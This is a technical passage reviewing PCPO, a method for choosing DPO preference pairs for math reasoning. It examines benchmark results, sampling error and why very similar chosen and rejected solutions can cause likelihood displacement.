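| | OlympiadBench | 38.5 / 44.9 | 40.1 / 45.0 | 39.9 / 44.7 | 40.3 / 45.0 |
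| | AMC23 | 47.5 / 60.0 | 52.5 / 57.5 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 57.5 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 92.9 / 93.9 | 92.7 / 93.9 | 93.1 / 94.0 | 93.3 / 94.1 |
| | MATH-500 | 81.0 / 83.0 | 79.8 / 83.6 | 80.8 / 83.0 | 81.4 / 83.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 43.4 / 46.1 | 44.6 / 47.7 | 44.6 / 48.1 | 44.3 / 48.7 |
| | AMC23 | 62.5 / 70.0 | 65.0 / 70.0 | 67.5 / 70.0 | 67.5 / 75.0 |

PCPO scores highest outright in 27 of the 32 comparisons. It ties with ScPO on Mathstral's vote score for GSM8K and on AMC23 with greedy decoding for both Qwen models, and with IRPO on Qwen2.5-7B's vote score for OlympiadBench. It scores below the other two methods only on OlympiadBench with greedy decoding for Qwen2.5-Math, at 44.3% against 44.6% for both. After one round, PCPO was behind at least one of the other methods in eight of the 32 comparisons.

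Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from training on right and wrong answers, however they were paired. Llama gained 9.8 points with IRPO, 10.3 with ScPO and 11.5 with PCPO, so better pairs account for between one and two points. On the three harder tests, part of PCPO's lead comes from the other methods making Llama worse. IRPO lowered its greedy accuracy on all three, and on AMC23 it went from solving four problems to solving none. PCPO leads IRPO by ten points on AMC23 only because it left the untrained model's score unchanged. Yang and colleagues give this lead as 15 points in their discussion, but that figure is from the first round, while the other leads they quote with it are from the second.

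The Qwen models gained little from any of the three methods. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers had already refined the models with repeated fine-tuning and a reward model, so this training data had little to add. Another likely reason is that a model that solves 92% of grade-school problems produces few wrong answers to pair with correct ones. When training barely changes a model, the choice of pairs can't make much difference, so the Qwen results are weak evidence either way about most-similar pairing.

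### Training every method's pairs with the same loss

PCPO also weights its loss by similarity, so its lead in the main results could come from the pairs or from the weights. To separate them, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with plain DPO on each method's pairs. These are the scores after two rounds:

| Test | IRPO's pairs | ScPO's pairs | PCPO's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.7 / 88.2 | 81.3 / 88.6 | 81.9 / 89.0 |
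| MATH-500 | 30.0 / 35.8 | 31.6 / 38.8 | 31.8 / 39.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4 / 8.1 | 7.0 / 8.7 | 9.3 / 12.1 |
| AMC23 | 0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 12.5 | 7.5 / 15.0 |

PCPO's pairs did best on every test, but some of these leads are tiny. With greedy decoding, the model trained on PCPO's pairs solved only two or three more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than the one trained on IRPO's, and one more MATH-500 problem than the one trained on ScPO's. The largest gap is on OlympiadBench, where the model solved 27 more problems by voting when trained on PCPO's pairs than on IRPO's. After one round of training, the three methods' OlympiadBench accuracies with voting were 11.0%, 11.0% and 10.8%. In the second round, PCPO's rose while the other two fell below the untrained model's.

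Even with the same loss, PCPO and IRPO differ in more than their use of similarity. PCPO draws most of its pairs from hard problems, whereas IRPO, as Pang and colleagues designed it, takes the same number from every problem. Yang and colleagues don't report how many pairs per problem their version of IRPO used. If they kept the original design, a larger share of PCPO's pairs would have come from hard problems, and that alone might raise scores on olympiad questions. A comparison with random pairing, using one pair per wrong response, would have ruled this out.

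IRPO is a better baseline than ScPO for judging the effect of similarity because it sorts responses by the same known answers as PCPO. The original ScPO can use votes in place of known answers, and Yang and colleagues describe their version as choosing the most frequent answer. To the extent that it relied on votes, some of its pairs will have been mislabelled for reasons unrelated to similarity.

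### Other losses

Yang and colleagues then tried PCPO's pairs with four variants of DPO, for one round on Llama. RPO is one round of IRPO's loss, which is DPO with the NLL term. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a target lead, so the model has no reason to push a pair further apart once it reaches the target. ORPO does without a reference model and adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning. TDPO adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model at each token. The table gives greedy accuracy with the usual pairs and then with PCPO's:

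| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.8 → 80.6 | 29.4 → 30.4 | 6.8 → 7.4 | 5.0 → 7.5 |
| RPO | 79.1 → 80.0 | 29.4 → 30.6 | 7.3 → 7.4 | 0 → 5.0 |
| IPO | 80.6 → 81.3 | 24.4 → 32.2 | 8.1 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 |
| ORPO | 81.6 → 81.9 | 27.0 → 29.0 | 8.0 → 8.6 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| TDPO | 79.8 → 79.7 | 29.8 → 30.4 | 7.7 → 8.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

Seventeen of the 20 scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell by a tenth of a point. All 20 corresponding votes rose too. This is the most consistent evidence in the paper that the pairs help, but the five results aren't independent. Every run started from the same model, and the five runs with PCPO's pairs presumably shared one set of sampled responses. If that set happened to be good, all five would have benefited.

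The largest change on MATH-500 by far was with IPO, where accuracy rose from 24.4% with the usual pairs to 32.2% with PCPO's pairs, but the untrained model already scored 30.8%. Of the 39 extra problems solved, 32 only make up for the drop that IPO caused with the usual pairs. The model trained on the usual pairs could still solve the problems when it sampled several responses, since voting over them gave 37.6%, above the untrained model's 34.2%. The problem was with its single most likely response, and PCPO's pairs avoided it. With only one run of each, it is unclear whether this would happen again.

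One round of training also did little on MATH-500, where the problems are harder. With PCPO's pairs, four of the five losses still left Llama slightly below its untrained score, and only IPO raised it above that score.

### How large is the sampling error?

A test is a sample of the problems someone might have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, when every answer is either right or wrong:

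$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of problems. With PCPO's 33.2% on MATH-500, this gives $\sqrt{0.332 \times 0.668 / 500}$, or 2.1 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama's other greedy scores, set beside PCPO's leads, gives:

| Test | Problems | PCPO's score | Standard error | Lead over IRPO | Lead over ScPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
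| GSM8K | 1,319 | 82.8% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 33.2% | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 9.5% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 10.0% | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Researchers conventionally treat a difference as significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. If the two models had answered separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times the figure in the table, or roughly 3 points on MATH-500.

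But they answered the same problems, and Miller recommends a paired test for this case. An easy problem that both models solve, or a hard one that both miss, says nothing about which model is better. Only the problems on which they disagree matter. If PCPO alone solved $b$ problems and the rival alone solved $c$, the lead is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

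On MATH-500, PCPO's Llama solved 166 problems and ScPO's solved 161, a lead of 1.0 points. If PCPO's alone solved 33 problems and ScPO's alone solved 28, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Yang and colleagues report only the totals, so the actual counts, $b$ and $c$, are unknown, but the lead would not be statistically significant whatever they were. In the best case for PCPO, the models disagreed on just five problems and PCPO's solved all five. If the models were equally accurate, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur by chance one time in sixteen, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in twenty.

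In one case, the totals are enough for an exact paired test. After the second round, Llama trained with IRPO solved none of the 40 AMC23 problems and Llama trained with PCPO solved four, so the two models disagreed on exactly four problems. Chance alone would produce a 4–0 split in either direction one time in eight. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so PCPO's ten-point lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

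*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs on many tests, including MATH-500, and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. The errors in the table above can therefore serve as rough estimates of the paired errors missing for the other comparisons. Most of the leads on single tests are within two of these standard errors, but the 2.8-point lead over IRPO on OlympiadBench is about two and a half.

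Combining the four tests, which contain 2,534 problems in total, gives a clearer answer. The percentages can be converted back into counts to within one or two problems. The standard errors below again use Wang's rule, and the last row treats the four models as independent.

| Seed model | Extra problems solved, PCPO over IRPO | PCPO over ScPO | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58 | 34 | 19 |
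| Mathstral-7B | 43 | about 35 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 9 | about 13 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 15 | about 3 | 18 |
| All four | about 125 | about 85 | 38 |

PCPO's lead over IRPO is about three standard errors on Llama and two on Mathstral, too large to attribute to the choice of test problems. Its lead over ScPO is a little under two standard errors on each of these models, and somewhat over two across all four models together. Neither Qwen model shows a detectable difference. The true standard errors may be smaller, because models trained from the same seed at a very low learning rate probably agree more often than the pairs of models Wang studied.

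PCPO's lead is smaller in the runs that use a single loss, which bear most directly on whether its pairs are better. With plain DPO, Llama solved about 28 more problems when trained on PCPO's pairs than on IRPO's, and about 26 more than on ScPO's, with a standard error of 19. The lead over IRPO is thus only about half the earlier 58 problems, and could plausibly be chance.

### One training run per method

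These errors account for chance in testing but not in training. Two runs of the same method would sample different responses, make different pairs and produce somewhat different models. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but their results between rounds give a rough idea of how much scores can move. IRPO's score on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 75.2% to 77.6% with a second round, a bigger change than any gap between methods on that model and test. PCPO's greedy AMC23 score on the same model rose from 45.0% to 57.5%. Some of this is learning, but learning can't explain why PCPO's AMC23 score for Llama fell from 15.0% to 10.0%.

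Random variation in training doesn't always add much to the differences between models' results. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. On one question-answering test, these models differed significantly more often than chance would predict, and on another less often. Only repeated runs of PCPO and the methods it is compared with would show which case applies here.

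Random sampling of answers also adds error. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. Scores on AMC23 varied by up to 13 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. This problem affects PCPO's voting scores but not its greedy scores, which involve no sampling.

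The PCPO paper may show an example of this. Two of its tables appear to report the same pair of Llama models after one round of plain DPO, and the greedy scores match exactly. But the AMC23 vote score with PCPO's pairs is 10.0% in one table and 15.0% in the other, and the GSM8K vote score with IRPO's pairs is 88.1% in one and 87.4% in the other. Either someone reran some of the votes or one of the tables contains errors.

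Repeating runs is practical in this field. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active and random selection of DPO training data, reports means and variances over several seeds. PCPO uses a different kind of selection, but the same design would suit a test of similarity.

### The missing comparisons

Four further runs, all with plain DPO and the same sampled responses, would help to show which part of PCPO's procedure does the work:

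- **Nearest by edit distance alone.** This would test whether the token probabilities add anything.
- **A random pick from the nearest eight.** This keeps one pair per wrong response, and so the same mix of easy and hard problems, while removing most of the similarity. The shortlist rules out few candidates, so it is close to the random control that the comparison with IRPO lacks.
- **The most distant right response.** If dissimilar pairs also beat IRPO's, similarity could hardly be the reason that PCPO does.
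- **All pairs.** This would show whether the pairs that PCPO discards had anything to teach.

Testing a random pick seems most urgent, because it is the simplest way to find out whether PCPO gains from matching similar answers or just from drawing more of its pairs from hard problems.

Other researchers could run all four, since Yang and colleagues released their code and published the paper in the Findings of ACL 2025. But there seems to be no independent replication, nor any later paper that reports PCPO's scores as a baseline. A search for one may also turn up *PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2026), which presents Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization, an unrelated method for training image generators.

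## Why can pairs that are too alike backfire?

Training on a close pair can make the right solution less likely along with the wrong one. The two solutions share much of their text, so a training step that lowers the probability of the wrong solution can also lower the probability of the same words in the right one. DPO's loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on how far the right solution is ahead of the wrong one. Shared text before the first difference is mostly harmless, but shared text after it can make the right solution less likely.

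### Text before the first difference

An implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose two responses agree on every token before position $m$ and differ there. Because the earlier tokens follow identical text, their terms cancel, as they did in the apple example:

$$\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)=\beta\sum_{t\ge m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t\ge m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

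The cancellation is exact and holds throughout training. If two 200-token solutions share their first 150 tokens, their DPO loss is the same as for two 50-token responses to a longer prompt that already contains the shared opening. The loss doesn't depend on the opening's probability, though that probability may still change because the same network weights produce every token.

After the first difference, even identical tokens no longer cancel, because the model predicts them from different text.

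### One training step

The gradient of a response's log-probability has one number for each weight in the network. Together, these numbers give the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability fastest. Let $g_w$ be this gradient for the chosen response and $g_l$ for the rejected one. A DPO step changes the weights by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the $\sigma$ factor.

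For a small step, any quantity changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. (The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when two gradients point the same way.) Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use this to get the change in each response:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

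$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

This coupling is called gradient entanglement. A training step makes the chosen response less likely whenever the inner product of its gradient $g_w$ and the rejected response's gradient $g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. The same step changes the chosen response's lead over the rejected one by $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, where $C$ is positive. This change can't be negative, so the loss can improve even when the chosen response becomes less likely.

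A network with two weights gives an example small enough to check by hand. Let $g_w=(3,0)$, so its squared length is 9, and let $C=0.01$.

| Rejected gradient | Inner product | Its squared length | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3 | 17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | +0.20 |
| (4, 1) | 12 | 17 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 5 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

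The rejected gradients in the top two rows are equally long, but (4, 1) points in nearly the same direction as the chosen gradient. As a result, both responses become less likely, and the chosen response's lead grows by only a tenth as much. DPO doesn't compensate by giving the pair a larger weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows in a simplified model that each update follows the difference between the two responses' features, and that every pair starts with the same $\sigma$ factor of one half.

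The bottom row shows that similar gradients don't always lower the chosen response. Here both responses become more likely, because the chosen gradient is the longer of the two. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, the chosen response falls only when

$$\cos\varphi>\frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}$$

This can't happen if the two gradients are equally long, however alike they are. When their cosine is 0.5, the rejected gradient must be more than twice as long as the chosen one, but at 0.98 it need only be about 2% longer, so a slight imbalance is enough for very similar responses. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer one.

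However, a high cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients doesn't prove that training will make the chosen response less likely. A long shared opening adds the same large component to both gradients, which brings the cosine close to 1. But this component increases the inner product and the chosen gradient's squared length by the same amount, so by itself it doesn't bring the chosen response's probability any closer to falling.

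### Shared words after the mistake

Yuan and colleagues then consider two responses that differ by one token in the middle. In a simplified model where training adjusts each position's token scores directly, a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the shared opening tokens unchanged. It raises the probability of the chosen response's token at the point where the two differ, but lowers the probability of every shared token after it. The longer this shared ending, the more likely the chosen response's overall probability is to fall.

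The result assumes that the shared tokens are more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, an assumption taken from an earlier paper by Pal and colleagues. DPO raises the probability of each shared token in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one. It pushes harder on less probable tokens, so the downward push is stronger. The model also treats the two contexts as so alike that both pushes act on the same scores.

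In the apple problem, suppose both solutions end with the same words after "12" and "7", and the model initially gave "12" and "7" equal probability. The log-probability of "12" then rises by 1 in units of $C$. Suppose also that a later shared token has probability $p$ after "12" and $q$ after "7", and that a single alternative token has the remaining probability in each case. The formula for the change in the shared token's log-probability after "12" then reduces to $-2(1-p)(p-q)$, in the same units.

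| Probability after "12" | After "7" | Change per token | Tokens needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.0002 | 5,000 |

Thirteen words that the model is uncertain about can therefore undo the gain on the number that matters, while words it is nearly certain about have almost no effect. Solutions to school problems contain many near-certain tokens, which should limit the damage.

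PCPO's agreement score also helps here. When a token is less probable after the mistake, its agreement is $q/p$, and the fall disappears as this ratio approaches 1. If two candidates have the same number of matching tokens, PCPO picks the one with the higher total agreement, which is usually the safer choice in this model. Edit distance doesn't provide this protection. But PCPO's score also rises with every extra match, so it still favours partners that share a lot of text after the mistake.

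Yuan and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, by training it to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen and rejected responses were "Positive" and "Negative", either alone or followed by "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". Training made the chosen response more likely only when it was a single word, and the longer ending reduced its probability more than the shorter one. In a version that opened with "It has a", the gradients for the two responses pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, and in almost the same direction at some of the shared words. These results match the theory well, but every pair in these datasets had the same ending, so training repeatedly pushed down the same few words, while real solutions vary much more.

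The one-pair calculation also ignores how pairs affect each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which one step on a single pair raised the chosen response's likelihood and lowered the rejected one's. With many pairs, updates from one pair also changed the likelihoods of related responses in others, and the paper suggests that this interference may cause likelihood displacement. A correct response used as the most similar partner for several wrong ones could be especially exposed, since the update from each pair affects it.

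### Similarity inside the model

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that similar pairs cause displacement. They call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest test, a model is prompted to answer in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

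This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who prove that the chosen response's probability rises when both responses are a single token. But their proof assumes that only the network's last layer is trained and that the model begins with equal probability on a set of candidate words, whereas Razin and colleagues trained the whole network.

Their explanation involves hidden embeddings. At each position, the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, from which its last layer calculates the probabilities of the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Their measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), is

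$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but uses embeddings instead. If the vectors in the two-weight example were summed embeddings, the pair with (1, 4) would score −6 and the pair with (4, 1) would score 3. In theory, the higher the score, the more the chosen response's probability should fall. To derive the score, Razin and colleagues treat the embeddings as if training could adjust them directly. They also set a group of coefficients to one, having found them to be mostly positive. With these simplifications, computing the score takes only one pass through the data and no gradients.

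They then compared how well CHES and edit distance predict displacement. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses, by each measure, took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The CHES ranking matched the degree of displacement perfectly for all three models they tried. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring group and more likely in the lowest. Edit distance predicted almost nothing, and chosen responses became more likely in nearly all the groups ranked that way.

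Similar wording therefore does not reliably predict that a pair will backfire, at least for chat. This result may not fully apply to mathematics, because two chat responses are probably rarely as similar as two solutions that differ by one number. If UltraFeedback has few pairs that similar, even the group with the smallest edit distances would not test their effect.

CHES also partly measures length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one, because the inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive and a longer rejected response adds more of them. PCPO, by contrast, favours long correct responses in its selection and penalises long incorrect ones in its weights, so its pairs could be close in wording and still have a low CHES score.

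### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues also tested whether removing high-scoring pairs helps, in an experiment on refusals rather than mathematics. They took unsafe prompts from the safety test SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model, and trained it to prefer refusing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

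Training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability away from refusals and towards harmful answers, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised term to the loss, like IRPO's NLL term, also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again above 15%. This supports the general point in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) that widening the preferred response's lead over the rejected one is a good substitute for the real goal when pairs clearly distinguish better responses from worse.

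A mathematics pair has one right answer and one wrong answer. In the refusal experiment, the harmful pairs were mostly two refusals or two non-refusals, while pairs with one of each tended to have lower CHES scores. By that comparison, PCPO's pairs look fairly safe. But two solutions that differ by a single number might have internal representations as similar as those of two refusals. Computing CHES scores for PCPO's pairs would test this and take little compute.

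### Pairing by greatest edit distance

Hwang and colleagues took the opposite approach to PCPO. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and paired each right solution with the wrong one at the greatest edit distance, using each solution only once. As their reason, they cite Pal and colleagues, who, according to Yuan and colleagues, found that chosen responses became less likely when the edit distance within pairs was small.

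Hwang and colleagues never compared distant pairs with random or close ones, so their results can't show that distance helps. DPO on a subset of the distant pairs, one for each of 5,800 problems, raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 63.7% to 66.6% on GSM8K. On the harder MATH test, DPO on the full set raised DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 34.82% to 34.92%. Distant pairs can improve a model, but these gains are no larger than those from other ways of pairing. Hwang and colleagues got better results from pairs of continuations that start at the first wrong step and follow the same correct steps, which cancel out in the DPO loss.

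Hwang and colleagues also ran into a problem that edit distance couldn't prevent. All their solutions ended with a sentence like "The answer is 12". When the rejected solutions kept this sentence, accuracy fell sharply, and the trained model gave final answers that contradicted its own reasoning. They blame confusion between two definite statements, and they cut the sentence from every rejected solution. The mechanism described by Yuan and colleagues could also explain the problem, since "The answer is" is shared text that follows the mistake. We can't tell which explanation is right without a record of the token probabilities.

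### Losses that protect the chosen response

Another option is to keep the close pairs and change the loss. PCPO already does this to some extent, because its loss includes IRPO's NLL term. With this term, the chosen response falls only if

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta\,c\,|y_w|}\right)\|g_w\|^2$$

where $c$ is the $\sigma$ factor, equal to one half at the start of a round. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, the fraction is 0.10 with IRPO's settings and only 0.02 with PCPO's, which have a larger $\beta$. In the two-weight example, the inner product exceeded the limit by a third, so at first neither version would have stopped the fall. The term gains influence later, as the lead grows and $c$ shrinks.

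The difference in $\beta$ may be one reason why the NLL term helped in Pang and colleagues' experiments but not in Yang and colleagues'. It can't be the whole explanation, because a larger $\beta$ also makes the gradient of the DPO loss shrink sooner as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows.

The strength of the NLL term also depends on whether it is averaged over tokens. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyse a version that isn't divided by length. With common settings, it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and they warn that it can dominate training and pull the model far from the reference. In *ChainPrune*, a method for shortening long chains of reasoning, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also leave out the division, and they describe the NLL term as crucial. Their rejected solutions are always longer than the chosen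 ones, and such pairs tend to have high CHES scores.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that this prevents a fall without doing much to produce a rise. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the rejected response's current probability with a mixture:

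$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the original probability, even if the model stops producing the rejected response altogether. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the chosen response more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability if every step reduces the loss, a guarantee that plain DPO lacks.

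They compared the losses on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on a set of reasoning pairs and tested on GSM8K:

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45% |
| DPO with NLL term | 26.91% |
| DPOP | 29.04% |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95% |

Each score comes from one training run and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Bounded-DPO's lead over DPO is about twice that, so it may well be real, but the other differences could easily be due to chance.

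Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty for leaving the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether this penalty covers every possible response or only those in the training data. In the second case, under mild assumptions, the best model gives each training response at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. This limit applies to both chosen and rejected responses, however similar they are, so avoiding close pairs can't rule out displacement.

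The SquaredPO loss replaces the penalty with one whose lowest point is at the original probability. It works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and that $\beta$ doubles when the response's probability halves. In the paper's tests on summarising Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO, but the paper didn't include tests on mathematics.

Some researchers have needed a fix of this kind to get usable text. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a paper on teaching a model new words, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses until the model's writing degenerated. Training became much more stable with APO-up, a variant that also rewards raising the chosen response's probability above its starting value.

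### Nearly correct answers in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization also trains a model to make right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement when this method was used on mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled eight solutions, updated the model once, measured how much the log-probability of the right solutions had changed, and reset the model before the next problem.

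On many problems, training barely made the right solutions more likely, and on some it made them less likely. When the researchers removed the downward push on wrong solutions, many of the gains became several times larger. The smallest gains came on problems where a wrong solution was nearly correct, or had the correct answer in the wrong format. In one such solution, the model is asked how many odd primes are below 30. It reasons soundly and lists the primes correctly, but leaves 29 out of the final set and answers 8 instead of 9. Making the whole solution less likely also makes all its correct steps less likely.

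When an extension of CHES to groups was used to rank the problems, its top ten included five of the ten problems with the smallest gains for one model and six for another, where chance would give about two. This is better evidence about mathematics than the refusal experiment, since it compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and finds that wrong responses do more harm when their embeddings resemble those of right ones, and when the model initially gave them a low probability.

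### A falling probability and accuracy

A model trained on close pairs may still solve just as many problems. A chosen solution is only one of a vast number of correct ones, and its probability was tiny to begin with. If the probability it loses goes to other correct solutions, accuracy doesn't fall. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

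In Pang and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO raised accuracy even though it made the chosen solutions less likely. Adding the NLL term reversed the fall in likelihood and raised accuracy much further, so such a fall may still be a sign that accuracy could improve further.

Raising the probability of right solutions isn't enough to improve accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed the downward push from the full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, it averaged 39.8% over five tests, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary method. About half of this gap comes from a single problem on one 30-problem test, so the gap is weak evidence that the push helps, but the larger gains in probability clearly didn't produce higher accuracy. Easing the push only on the most harmful tokens gave a slightly better average than the ordinary method, at 41.9%.

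The accuracy results for PCPO don't suggest that close pairs do serious harm. Under plain DPO, which does nothing to protect the chosen response, Llama did at least as well on all four tests when trained on PCPO's pairs as when trained on IRPO's. If displacement from close pairs were a large problem, it should have shown up most clearly there. Displacement could still have caused a small loss that was offset by the benefit of a clearer contrast or by PCPO's larger share of hard problems.

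## Is a small difference or a large quality gap the better guide?

PCPO pairs each wrong solution with the right one that differs from it least. Most other work on choosing preference pairs looks for two responses that differ a lot in quality. The two aims can conflict, because two nearly identical texts are usually about equally good.

DPO learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average hardly moved (6.1). An irrelevant difference can therefore do a lot of damage if it consistently goes with the chosen response,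 which is a reason to keep pairs close. But if the responses don't differ in quality, the model has nothing useful to learn.

### Dividing the quality gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the two aims in one score, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin (the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's), $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The last measure is cruder than PCPO's agreement score, which compares matched tokens one by one, because $p_\Delta$ is zero whenever two responses have the same total log-probability, even if they are unrelated.

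Pairs that Huang and Goyal sampled from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had an average reward margin of 0.028, an edit distance of 427 and a log-probability difference of 32. Three invented pairs on roughly that scale show how the formula trades one aim against the other:

| Pair | Reward margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 0.04 | 400 | 99 | 2.0 |
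| Closer | 0.03 | 250 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Nearly identical | 0.001 | 50 | 9 | 0.4 |

The closer pair scores highest even though its margin is smaller than the more distant pair's. The nearly identical pair scores lowest because it has almost no quality gap.

This balance depends on the reward model's scale. For margins as small as these, the numerator, $\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5$, is almost exactly a quarter of the margin. With a reward model whose margins range from 5 to 10, it would rise only from 0.493 to 0.49995, so choosing pairs by DCRM would in effect mean choosing the closest pair, regardless of the size of the quality gap.

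### Chat results

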